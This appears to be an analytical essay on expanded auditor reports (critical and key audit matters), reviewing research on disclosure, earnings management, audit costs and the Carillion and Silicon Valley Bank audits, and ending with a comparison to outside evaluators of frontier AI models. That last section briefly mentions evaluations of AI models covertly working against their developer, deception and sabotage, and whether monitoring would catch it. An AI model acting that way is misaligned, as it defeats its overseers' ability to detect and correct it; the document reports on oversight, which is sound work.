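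That limit still leaves room for errors that matter to investors. If the food group has 500 million shares, a penny a share is £5 million, or half its £10 million materiality threshold. Managers who are a penny a share short of analysts' forecasts could overstate profit by that amount without making a material error, and investors would still be better off if the auditor stopped them.

A more basic problem is that a published matter reveals little about how well the auditor dealt with it. In *The art of conversation*, Minutti-Meza argues that expanded reports will improve audits only if they expose poor work that nobody knew about and better work costs the auditor less than the expected lawsuits and loss of reputation. Investors usually cannot tell a thorough goodwill audit from a poor one from a paragraph about it, so the reports may add little accountability.

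### Changes to the notes

Burke and colleagues (2023) compared the notes to US companies' accounts before and after the CAM requirement and found significant changes in the notes that CAMs refer to. The American Accounting Association's *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, a summary of the study, attributes these changes to managers anticipating the auditor's disclosure. The study also found that share prices could fall when a CAM was unexpected, which gives managers a good reason to publish the information first.

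In the PCAOB's 2020 survey, 39 per cent of the 902 audit partners said the company they audited had changed its accounts or other reporting because of CAMs. In a survey of 920 partners the following year, the figure was 25 per cent for large accelerated filers, which were in their second year of CAMs, and 23 per cent for other companies, most of which were in their first. Most of the partners who reported a change said the company had added detail or made small edits so that its wording matched the auditor's.

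Companies would naturally change their notes less in the second year, because a company that has improved a note does not need to improve it again. That does not explain why smaller companies changed their notes less in their first year than large companies had in theirs. The smaller companies may have had more time to copy other companies' notes, and their auditors reported fewer critical audit matters.

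Company executives gave a different account. Several told PCAOB staff that they had compared their planned notes with the auditor's draft, but none reported making significant changes. The two accounts may describe the same edits, since an executive could easily consider an extra sentence about a discount rate insignificant. Some audit committee chairs in the second round of interviews said CAMs had led to deeper discussions with management and more robust disclosures. Hardly anyone reported changes beyond the wording, and only 2 per cent of partners in the 2020 survey said that a company had altered its internal controls because of a CAM.

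An experiment supports the idea that CAMs cause some of these changes. In *The Effect of Auditor Reporting Choice and Audit Committee Oversight*, Fuller, Joe and Luippold (2021) studied how the auditor's reporting and the audit committee's effectiveness together affect what managers disclose about complex estimates. According to Drake and colleagues, who cite a 2019 draft of the paper, managers responded to CAMs by disclosing more.

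Some investors told the PCAOB that CAMs add nothing to what companies disclose elsewhere. Even if they are right, CAMs may have prompted some of those disclosures, because managers can add information after seeing the auditor's draft.

However, a longer note is not necessarily better, because a company can match the auditor's wording without telling investors anything new. The surveys do not distinguish these edits from new information.

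### The tax studies

Drake and colleagues looked for changes in the reported figures as well as the wording. They chose tax because auditors of large US companies often name it as a CAM, and because companies publish enough detail about their tax to link a CAM to particular accounts.

Tax is also one of the last figures a company settles before it announces its profit. Suppose a company has 50 million shares and a pre-tax profit of $100 million. Analysts expect earnings of $1.52 a share, based on a tax rate of 25 per cent. At that rate the company would earn $75 million after tax, or $1.50 a share, and miss the forecast. If management decides the rate should be 24 per cent, earnings rise to $76 million, or $1.52 a share, and the company meets it. The lower rate may be correct, but if many companies lower their rates when they would otherwise miss a forecast, some of them are probably managing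 their earnings.

In their 2021 draft, the researchers counted the companies that would have missed the forecast at the tax rate analysts expected but met it at the rate they reported. They compared 170 large companies whose auditors reported a tax CAM for 2019 with 632 whose auditors reported only other CAMs. Between 2018 and 2019, this kind of earnings management became about 25 per cent less likely at companies with a tax CAM. The researchers' calculation implies a fall from about 18 to 13.5 per cent, or only about eight of the 170 companies.

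Companies with tax CAMs also increased the reserves they hold in case the tax authorities reject their claims by more than other companies did, mainly for claims made in earlier years. A company cannot change a claim on a past tax return, only its estimate of whether the claim will be accepted, so someone had apparently reviewed the old estimates.

Companies with critical audit matters (CAMs) about tax became more likely to lengthen their tax notes and to use a higher proportion of words expressing uncertainty, but their audit fees did not rise by more than other companies' fees. Drake and colleagues inferred that managers had responded to the prospect of outside attention and that auditors had done little extra work. They acknowledged that they could not fully separate the managers' influence from the auditors', since both help shape the final accounts.

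The published version is more cautious. In *Disclosure of tax-related critical audit matters and tax-related outcomes*, Drake, Goldman and colleagues (2024) found no link between tax CAMs and broad signs of poor reporting, such as later corrections to the accounts, weak internal controls or comment letters from the SEC. Companies with tax CAMs also did not become more or less aggressive in avoiding tax. The researchers did find less tax-related earnings management, larger reserves and more reliable estimates of tax owed, but all three effects were modest and none lasted into the second year.

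Shipman (2023), in *New audit rules had little effect on companies, study finds*, reports that the sample had grown to 1,298 companies, 298 of them with tax CAMs. Nathan Goldman, one of the researchers, called 2019 "a slight bump in the road" and told him that the 2020 figures had essentially returned to 2018 levels.

One explanation is that managers were careful in the first year, then relaxed when they saw that nobody reacted to the CAMs. The pandemic may also have hidden a continuing effect in 2020, when many companies' profits and forecasts were unusual. Or part of the drop in 2019 could have been a return to normal. In the 2021 draft, tax-related earnings management fell from 2015 to 2017, then jumped in 2018, when a large cut in US corporate tax took effect. However, companies without tax CAMs did not show the same drop in 2019.

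### Whether UK audits improved

The main dispute about audit quality is whether it improved with the first expanded UK reports in 2013. Reid and colleagues concluded that it did, while Gutierrez and colleagues found no change.

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so both teams looked for signs that managers had distorted the accounts. They measured unexplained accruals, the part of the gap between profit and cash that a company's circumstances do not explain. At the premium-listed companies in Reid's 2015 draft, these accruals fell from an average of 7.8 per cent of assets to 5.9 per cent.

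In *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs*, Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019) also counted companies that beat analysts' forecasts by no more than a penny or so a share. Some companies will do this by luck, but a large number suggests that managers are adjusting estimates to beat the forecast. The proportion of such companies fell from 34.0 to 25.9 per cent. The third measure was the size of the share price reaction to unexpected profits, which grew after the reform. This could mean that investors had come to trust the profit figures more.

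| | Reid and colleagues | Gutierrez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Years** | One before the reform, one after | Two before, two after |
| **Companies left out** | Investment funds | Banks and other financial companies |
| **Comparison groups** | AIM companies; US companies | AIM companies |
| **Main measures** | Unexplained accruals; narrowly beating forecasts; price reaction to profits | Unexplained accruals |
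| **Result** | Improvement | No detectable change |

Both teams used difference-in-differences, as the share price studies did. Suppose that 34 per cent of premium companies narrowly beat their forecasts in the year before the reform and 26 per cent in the year after, while the figures for AIM companies were 30 and 27 per cent. Subtracting the 3-point fall at AIM companies from the 8-point fall at premium companies gives an estimated effect of a 5-percentage-point fall.

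The estimated effect depends heavily on the year before the reform. If only 27 per cent of premium companies had narrowly beaten their forecasts the year before that, the average for the two years would be 30.5 per cent, and the fall to 26 per cent would be 4.5 points. If the fall at AIM companies were still 3 points, the estimated effect would shrink from 5 points to 1.5.

To rule out an existing trend, Reid and colleagues compared the change in quality in the year of the reform with the change in the year before it, and found that quality had improved more in the year of the reform. But an unusually bad year just before the reform could produce the same result. In the example, the figures go from 27 to 34 to 26, so the second change looks much better than the first even though the companies ended up roughly where they began.

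It is unclear whether this happened, but it would help explain why Gutierrez and colleagues found that the accruals result depended on the years in the sample. According to Minutti-Meza, they also could not reproduce the results for narrowly beaten forecasts or for the price reaction to profits.

Reid's study has some advantages over its rival. It followed the same companies before and after the reform, 227 for accruals and 344 for forecasts. It also had a second comparison group, US companies, which resemble premium-listed companies more closely than AIM companies do. Premium-listed companies improved relative to both groups. The researchers checked one other possible cause, a new "strategic report" that these companies had to publish from the same date, and found in 40 cases that it covered the same main topics as the section it replaced.

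New audit committee reports began in the same year as the expanded audit reports, so even a real improvement might be due to the committees and not the auditors.

Reid and colleagues thought that leverage was the most likely mechanism, because quality seemed to rise without a clear increase in audit fees. That is reasonable if quality did rise, but one would also expect flat fees if auditors kept doing the same audits and only wrote more about them. IFAC, summarising an early draft of the Gutierrez study, notes that regulators had not expected auditors to change their methods much, since the new report mostly made public what auditors already told audit committees.

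### Results from other countries

Studies elsewhere are similarly divided, and those that found better audits tend to have weaker designs. Li and colleagues (2019) found higher audit quality and higher fees in New Zealand after the reform there, but they had no comparison group and used samples of only 91 and 122 annual observations. Zeng and colleagues (2020) found an improvement in mainland China using a comparison group of about 90 companies. Liao and colleagues used much larger groups and found no change in audit quality in either mainland China or Hong Kong.

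Burke's team found no overall change at large US companies in their 2020 draft. Gutierrez and colleagues, also in a draft study, found no change on AIM, which is more informative because its smaller companies probably had more room for improvement.

Drake and colleagues argue that studies like these may miss real effects by grouping all matters together. If an auditor names a legal claim, there is no reason to expect the company's accruals to change, so including such cases dilutes any effect on the accounts that auditors did name. This is a good argument for studying one account at a time, but when Drake's team did so, they found only a modest effect that disappeared within a year.

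### Managers and auditors in experiments

Researchers have also tested managers' decisions in invented cases, where events such as tax reform or a pandemic can't affect the results. Klueber, Gold and Pott (2018), whose work Drake and colleagues review, found that key audit matters (KAMs) made managers less likely to manage earnings, but only when the KAMs were highly precise. If managers at real companies behave the same way, a KAM that would fit any company in the industry would have little influence on them. That could help explain why most studies of real accounts find so little effect.

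A CAM might affect how managers run the business as well as how they report on it. In *The Effect of Increased Audit Disclosure on Managers' Real Operating Decisions*, Bentley, Lambert and Wang (2021) studied two operating decisions: whether to make a loan that would raise or lower the average risk of a bank's lending, and whether to hedge against commodity price changes or speculate on them. They expected a CAM to make disclosure more costly for the company.

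Reporting critical audit matters could discourage sensible business decisions. An airline that hedges its fuel costs is less exposed to a jump in the oil price, but it has to value the hedging contracts in its accounts, and the auditor may find those values hard to check. If managers dislike seeing the contracts named in the audit report, they might hedge less. The accounts would then be simpler, but investors would own a riskier company.

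Auditors may also change their behaviour, sometimes for the worse. Asbahr and Ruhnke (2019) asked auditors how large a correction to an accounting estimate they would propose. Minutti-Meza reports that the auditors proposed smaller corrections when the estimate was a KAM. The researchers suggest that the KAM may act as a "moral license", meaning that auditors feel freer to let the estimate stand once they have warned readers about it.

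Suppose the food group's auditor believes goodwill is £8 million too high, just under the materiality threshold. An auditor with no way to mention the problem might press management to correct the full amount, while one who has already described the valuation as uncertain might accept a £4 million correction or let the matter go. A PCAOB member raised a similar worry in 2011 about the proposed auditor's discussion and analysis.

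This is the opposite of the leverage argument, in which the power to name an estimate in the audit report helps the auditor get it corrected. Here, that power makes the correction seem less necessary. Both effects could occur in different audits, and a study of average accruals would then show little change. The evidence for the second effect is also only one experiment, in which the auditors did not have to deal with a client or worry about an inspection.

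In PCAOB surveys, 3 per cent of partners on large companies' audits said in 2020 that they had changed their audit procedures because of critical audit matters (CAMs), and fewer than 1 per cent of partners on smaller companies' audits said so the next year. These figures don't show whether auditors more often push harder or less hard for corrections, because partners could do either while carrying out the same tests. At least one company did see more audit work. An executive told PCAOB staff that the auditor had brought in a specialist for the first time on a matter that became a CAM, and had billed the company for it.

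### What the new reports cost

Audit firms did most of their spending on CAMs before they had published many of them. By April 2020, the Big Four firms had spent an average of 23,000 hours each on developing procedures and 14,600 hours on training, according to the PCAOB. Partners accounted for more than half of the development time. PCAOB staff estimated the cost at about $6.5 million per firm. Four other large firms spent about $1 million each.

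The Big Four firms had an average of 788 US-listed clients at the time, so $6.5 million comes to a little over $8,000 per client. The staff based their estimate on what the firms paid their employees rather than what they could have charged clients for the same hours, so the true cost was probably higher. The cost was mostly one-time, as the average total per Big Four firm rose by only about 4,200 hours over the next year.

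Audit teams also had to choose and write the CAMs each year. Partners estimated that this took about 1 per cent of audit hours at large companies in the first year and 1.1 per cent in the second. At other companies it took 1.6 per cent in the first year. Half of the partners at large companies said CAMs took less time in the second year than in the first, and a third said they took the same amount.

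Neither PCAOB staff nor Bochkay and colleagues found that critical audit matters (CAMs) affected large companies' audit fees in the first year. At smaller companies, PCAOB staff found that fees rose by 3.0 per cent and audit hours by 6.6 per cent. The staff did not consider these increases economically large, and explained that drafting a CAM takes up a bigger share of a small audit.

The increase in hours is much larger than the partners' estimates of the time they spent on CAMs. On a 2,000-hour audit, they would have spent 32 hours on CAMs, but a 6.6 per cent increase is 132 hours. Extra testing because of CAMs probably does not explain the gap, since almost none of the partners at smaller companies reported changing their procedures. The pandemic and new PCAOB rules on auditing estimates probably explain some of it, although the staff tried to allow for other influences. The real effect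 of CAMs on smaller companies' fees may therefore have been below 3 per cent.

The UK figures are similar. Reid and colleagues found that audit fees at premium-listed companies were 3.4 per cent higher after the reform, but the increase was only marginally significant. Fees had risen by about as much the year before, and the rise after the reform was not significantly larger than at AIM companies.

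### Delays and guarded conversations

Companies and audit firms had predicted other drawbacks. Bochkay and colleagues read the 88 letters that the PCAOB received on its 2016 proposal and counted 64 mentions of possible drawbacks. The most common, with 20 mentions, was that auditors and audit committees would talk less openly or come into conflict. Another 11 mentions were of extra work, especially in the rush to finish an audit.

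If that rush had become much worse, auditors would have signed their reports later. PCAOB staff found no delay at either large or smaller companies. In the UK, Reid and colleagues found no significant change in the time between the year-end and the auditor's signature. US auditors began signing sooner over the same period, so the reform might conceivably have prevented a similar improvement in the UK, but the comparison with AIM showed no sign of this.

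There is also little evidence that CAMs have made conversations with auditors more guarded, though this is harder to test. In the PCAOB's second partner survey, 58 per cent of those auditing large companies said that CAMs had made no real difference to their communication with the audit committee, and 41 per cent said that CAMs had improved it. Among those auditing smaller companies, the figures were 66 and 32 per cent. Most of the audit committee chairs and executives whom staff interviewed also said that the nature of their discussions had not changed, although some had noticed more attention to the topics that became CAMs.

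Commenters had worried even more that auditors would reveal facts a company had not published, a concern that came up 36 times in the 88 letters. After the reports came out, none of the 22 chairs and executives in the first round of PCAOB interviews expressed this concern, probably because companies had seen the drafts and could publish anything new first.

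## Whether the matters named are where trouble later appears

Expanded reports could be worth their cost if auditors tend to name the accounts that later go wrong, because investors could use the list to decide where to look. There is little evidence that auditors do this. Two well-known collapses show that an auditor can identify the right risk and then audit it badly, or can omit the danger that destroys the company. Studies of many companies give mixed results, but even a well-chosen list might predict trouble poorly.

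### Carillion

Carillion was a British company that built and maintained hospitals, roads and railways. Its *Final Results* for 2016 reported a pre-tax profit of £146.7 million, and KPMG signed a clean opinion on the accounts. In July 2017 the company announced an £845 million write-down. By September it had recorded contract provisions of £1,045 million, about seven times its 2016 profit, and a £134 million goodwill impairment, according to The Construction Index's *Carillion auditor fined a record £21m*. Carillion went into liquidation in January 2018.

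A builder records profit on a long contract as the work progresses, so the profit depends on forecasts. Suppose a half-finished hospital has a price of £100 million and expected total costs of £90 million. The builder records half of the expected £10 million profit, or £5 million. If management also expects to win a £10 million claim against the customer for extra work, the expected profit doubles to £20 million and the recorded profit doubles to £10 million. Accounting rules allow this only when the claim meets certain criteria, and the auditor needs evidence that it does.

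According to the Financial Reporting Council's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1*, KPMG identified contracts and goodwill as significant risks. Since 2013, UK auditors had been required to consider such risks for publication. The regulator later reviewed eight large contracts that accounted for some of the largest provisions in 2017. KPMG had described seven of them as involving "the highest degree of judgement, estimate and challenge".

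But KPMG's work on the contracts was poor. It accepted cost forecasts that often had no evidence behind them, and in several cases it had evidence that claims did not meet the accounting criteria. Across the portfolio, it calculated an exposure of more than £250 million on the higher-risk contracts, or more than £600 million including other notable contracts. It nevertheless concluded that provisions of £50.1 million were reasonable.

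The provisions of 2017 resulted partly from improper accounting. In *Carillion plc (in liquidation)* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK markets regulator, found that the company's contract judgments had broken the accounting standard. In August and October 2016, Carillion's construction business reported about £172 million of "hard risks" to senior executives, meaning amounts that its managers had included in forecasts but thought they were unlikely to recover. This exceeded the whole group's pre-tax profit for the year. By April 2017 the figure was just over £310 million.

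A list of risks and procedures could not have shown investors how weak the audit was. KPMG completed procedures in a range of areas more than six weeks after the date of its report, then recorded them as if it had done them on time. This is a more serious version of the inaccurate descriptions that PCAOB inspectors have found in US reports.

Publishing the auditor's finding might have helped investors more than naming the risk. KPMG's actuaries thought that Carillion's pension assumptions would probably produce a liability "at the extreme weak limit", and that moving some of them to the middle of KPMG's range would add at least £200 million to it. Investors would have learned a lot from a key observation that said this, but an auditor willing to publish it would probably also have been willing to make management change the figure.

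KPMG also did very little work on a facility through which banks paid Carillion's suppliers early and Carillion repaid the banks later. The facility covered £472 million of invoices at the end of 2016 and worked much like a loan, but Carillion did not disclose its nature and scale in the accounts.

In *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023), the Financial Reporting Council announced the penalties for these audits. KPMG's fine was the largest the regulator had ever imposed.

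### Silicon Valley Bank

KPMG signed its report on Silicon Valley Bank on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed. It named one critical audit matter (CAM), the bank's $939 million allowance for losses on loans and on lending promised but not yet paid out. KPMG described its work in some detail, including how its credit specialists had assessed the bank's default model and tested the ratings of individual borrowers.

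The bank's much larger problem was its bonds. It had invested a large inflow of deposits in long-term securities when interest rates were low and removed its hedges as rates rose, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). By the end of 2022, the bonds it classified as held to maturity had an unrealised loss of $15.1 billion, 16 times the allowance KPMG named. Erik Gordon, a business professor, said the auditors had pointed out a minor problem but missed a serious one, as CFO Brew's *Auditors overlooked critical matters in SBV audits* (2023) reported.

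KPMG can reasonably argue in its defence that the loss was public and easy to audit. The bank's balance sheet showed the bonds' market value of $76.2 billion beside their carrying value of $91.3 billion. Most were mortgage securities from US government agencies, with little credit risk. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* gives their average duration as 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would reduce their market value by roughly 6.2 per cent, or $4.7 billion. Valuing such bonds mostly means looking up prices, while estimating how many technology start-ups will default takes a great deal of judgment.

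Jack Pohlman, who led the audit, made a similar argument to US Senate investigators. He said the bonds would all repay their full face value at maturity, so the loss would reverse over time. His account appears in *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff also found that KPMG had tested the bonds' market value and knew the exact loss before the bank published it.

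This defence works for the value of the bonds but not for their classification. A bank can classify bonds as held-to-maturity only if it is able to keep them, and that depends on its depositors. During 2022 the bank's non-interest-bearing deposits fell from $126 billion to $81 billion, and its short-term borrowing rose from $71 million to $13.6 billion. The Wall Street Journal (2023) noted that KPMG's report did not address whether the bank could continue to hold the bonds. That judgment affected a $91 billion account and involved the difficult task of predicting what depositors would do, so it could plausibly have been a CAM.

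The bank's survival would have been a critical audit matter only if KPMG had found it especially difficult to judge, and there are signs that the firm didn't give it much thought. The day before it signed, KPMG completed a checklist of 64 events or conditions that might threaten the bank's future, and answered "no" to all of them. Senate staff thought at least six were present. One was a fall of more than 20 per cent in the share price, which had dropped by about 66 per cent during 2022. Pohlman called that answer a documentation error, and KPMG disputed the other five.

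An auditor who overlooks a difficult question will not report it as a difficult judgment. Investors cannot tell from the absence of a CAM whether the auditor examined the question and found it easy or never examined it properly.

It is also not quite true that everything was already public. In earlier annual reports, the bank had published an estimate of how changes in interest rates would affect its long-term value. A draft had shown a $4.7 billion loss, but the bank deleted the estimate from the 2022 report. KPMG reviewed a draft with the deletion marked, and the Senate staff found no sign that anyone at the firm had questioned it. The estimate alone could not have been a CAM because it was outside the audited accounts, but it was relevant to whether the bank could keep its bonds.

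Hindsight makes Silicon Valley Bank's failure look more predictable than it was. KPMG's US chief, Paul Knopp, argued that auditors cannot know how markets and customers will behave after they sign, according to City A.M.'s *KPMG stands behind audit of Silicon Valley Bank*. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards, and said that no regulator had suggested in a review that the firm played a part in the failure.

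### Audit difficulty and business danger

Auditors choose CAMs by how hard a matter was to audit, while investors mostly want to know what could ruin the company. The matters that were hard to audit are often, but not always, the ones that could ruin it.

| | Little danger to the business | Great danger to the business |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to audit** | Cash in a current account | The market value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds |
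| **Hard to audit** | A complicated but small tax claim at a profitable company | Carillion's construction contracts |

Pohlman told the Senate staff that it was not KPMG's job to assess a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy". The lead partners on KPMG's audits of two other banks that failed in 2023, Signature and First Republic, agreed. Their view is broadly consistent with the standards, under which a badly run bank can still publish accurate accounts and receive a clean opinion.

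Auditors must consider one business danger directly: whether the company can survive for up to a year after the date of the accounts. But a US auditor whose doubt falls short of "substantial" may not have to publish anything. Investors had the same problem with the pass/fail opinion, and CAMs solve it only when the doubt also involves an especially difficult judgment.

Extending the standard to business risks would be difficult. Auditors are trained to check accounts, and they might be no better than analysts at judging strategy. If a bank's auditor published doubts about whether depositors would stay, some might leave because of it.

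Investors would probably not have learned much about the loss itself from a CAM about the bonds, because short sellers had been warning about it since January and the Financial Times had reported it two days before KPMG signed its audit report. They might have learned more if KPMG had written that the bank's ability to hold the bonds was difficult to judge, since the balance sheet did not include the auditor's view.

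The Signature Bank case is closer to Carillion's. According to the Senate staff, KPMG identified a significant risk of error and fraud in the bank's allowance for losses on commercial property loans. It then learned of a whistleblower's allegations of widespread mortgage fraud, but relied on an oral summary from the bank's law firm instead of investigating them independently. A longer list of matters would not have solved this problem, since KPMG had already identified the risk.

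### Studies of many companies

The most direct test of CAMs uses restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* covers 5,793 restatements announced between 2013 and 2022. It concludes that CAMs did not add to the public's understanding of restatement risk in the last four years of that period, when some companies had them.

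The center represents auditors, so it had no obvious reason to make its members' work look uninformative. But this is a weak test, because many of the accounts corrected in the most serious restatements probably came with no CAMs. The companies that made those restatements had average assets of $2.3 billion, compared with $18 billion for companies in general, and auditors of smaller companies did not have to report CAMs until the end of 2020.

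Reports on internal controls were not much better at predicting restatements. Companies that restated were more likely to have control problems, but the Center for Audit Quality found that disclosures of material weaknesses did not usually predict a later restatement. Its *Audit in Action* reports the same of the accounting issues that companies cited in these reports. One possible reason is that companies and auditors often recognise a weakness only after finding the error it caused.

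Managers' own lists of difficult judgments have predicted trouble somewhat better. US companies have to disclose their critical accounting policies, which cover their most difficult, subjective or complex judgments. *MD&A Disclosure of Critical Accounting Policies and Financial Reporting Risk* found that the policies disclosed in four areas, including revenue, predicted later restatements. These policies are defined much like CAMs, so it seems such a list could in principle contain a useful warning. Managers may have an advantage because they usually list several policies, while most US auditors now report one CAM.

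The wording of a matter may also be more informative than its topic. Küster and colleagues linked the text of key audit matters (KAMs) to later accounting problems, whereas Drake and colleagues found no link between simply having a tax CAM and later corrections or SEC queries. An investor learns little from a tax CAM if auditors name tax at hundreds of large companies.

### Why collapses are poor evidence

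A useful warning has to appear more often at companies that later get into trouble than at companies that don't. Suppose auditors name revenue as a critical audit matter at 400 of 1,000 companies, and 20 of the 1,000 later restate their revenue.

| | Later restated revenue | Did not restate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor named revenue** | 12 | 388 |
| **Auditor did not name revenue** | 8 | 592 |

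The auditors named revenue at 12 of the 20 companies that restated it, a hit rate of 60 per cent. They also named it at 388 of the other 980, a false-alarm rate of about 40 per cent. Companies where auditors named revenue had a 3 per cent chance of restating it, compared with 1.3 per cent for the rest. The naming is informative, but a restatement was still unlikely at any particular company where it occurred.

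Someone who studies only collapsed companies sees just the 20 in the first column. They can count the 12 where auditors gave the warning and the eight where auditors did not, but they cannot tell how often auditors gave the same warning at healthy companies.

Carillion shows why this matters, because contracts are an obvious risk at any large builder. The auditor of Kier Group, another British builder, also named the accounting for long-term contracts in the *Annual Report and Accounts 2016* (2016), as did Deloitte for the Australian builder CIMIC Group in its *2016 Annual Report* (2017). If every builder's auditor names contracts, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100 per cent, and investors cannot use the warning to tell one builder from another.

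Even these companies are not a clean comparison group, because a company that avoids collapse may still have had a poor audit. The Financial Reporting Council, for example, made adverse findings about PwC's audit of Kier's 2017 accounts in its *Final Decision Notice* (2022).

FOX Business' *Auditors didn't flag risks building up in banks* pointed out that Silicon Valley Bank was not the only financial institution with bond losses. If auditors had named bonds as a critical audit matter at all of them, they would have been right about Silicon Valley Bank but raised many false alarms elsewhere. The bank stood out because it had both large losses and depositors who were likely to withdraw their money at the same time, so only a specific description would have distinguished it.

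### What a fair test would need

Researchers would have to choose the companies before knowing which ones got into trouble, and then check whether the account that went wrong was the one the auditor had named. A CAM about goodwill should not count as a match if the company later restates its revenue.

They would also have to show that the auditor's choice added something to what investors could already predict. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2021), in *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk*, warn that companies' existing risk of error confounds nearly all studies that use restatements to measure audit quality. The same problem would affect a test of CAMs. A company with complicated contracts is likely to have more matters named and more restatements, even if its auditor picked only the usual topics for the industry.

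A restatement means the original accounts were wrong, but a write-down may only mean that the future turned out worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, as when a new competitor ruins a business whose goodwill the auditor had checked carefully. Restatements are therefore a better test of whether auditors miss errors, and later write-downs of whether they recognise uncertain estimates.

The hardest problem is that auditors' extra work on a CAM can remove the errors that would have led to a restatement. Suppose that 4 per cent of difficult accounts would contain a material error after an ordinary audit, compared with 1 per cent of easy ones. If auditors name every difficult account as a CAM and their extra work removes three-quarters of the errors, the rate for difficult accounts falls to 1 per cent, the same as for easy ones. A researcher would then find no link between CAMs and restatements,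 even though the auditors had named the right accounts.

To allow for this, researchers would need to count the errors that companies corrected before publication because their auditors required it. Investors never see those corrections, but audit inspectors can find them in the working papers. A regulator could take a random sample of audits and check whether the corrections were more common, or larger, in the accounts that auditors named than in other accounts.

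## How outside evaluators of AI models report, and what audit reports suggest

Some companies that build the most advanced AI models now let outside organisations examine their models and safety practices. These evaluators face much the same choice that auditors did before 2013. They can publish only a short verdict, or also describe what was hard to assess and what they found. They have few rules to follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

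### Who gets access and who controls publication

Outside evaluators have often tested a model shortly before its release, and their results have appeared in the developer's "system card", a document that accompanies a new model. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page has a heading for OpenAI's system card, under which it lists what Apollo told OpenAI about deception and sabotage by GPT-5.6 Sol. This is like an audit whose findings appear only in notes written by the client. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

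Two developers offered outside evaluators more in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive material. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

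OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it assesses | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
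| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its behaviour |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |

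Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. US law bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no such rule applies to Goodfire's work with OpenAI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", and critics said the company had not provided it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to people it had not approved in advance. In the UK, by contrast, company law entitles auditors to see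 a client's books and get explanations from its employees, so they don't depend on the client's goodwill.

The publishing rules are also unusual by audit standards. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps Apollo from publishing office gossip as a finding, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true but awkward remark out of the report if Apollo can't confirm it on its own. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

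OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It may also ask for publication to be delayed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but there is less reason to delay a finding about the pace of research.

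### What a METR report contains

On 5 November 2026 METR published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which deals with how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main details:

- **Conclusion.** Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it achieved between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.
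- **Scope.** The assessment covers one company up to October 2026, and asks how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR's guess is about 80 per cent.
- **Access.** For eleven weeks, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.
- **Assumptions.** The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
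- **Reliance on the developer.** The internal data and the interviews came from Anthropic. METR took no payment, but it used free computing credit from the company.

METR also reported that its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which fits poorly with its headline result. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Few auditors publish anything comparable. METR gave readers both ends of the range and the choices that change the estimate, which is the kind of detail Elizabeth Mooney had wanted from PwC on Rolls-Royce.

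METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

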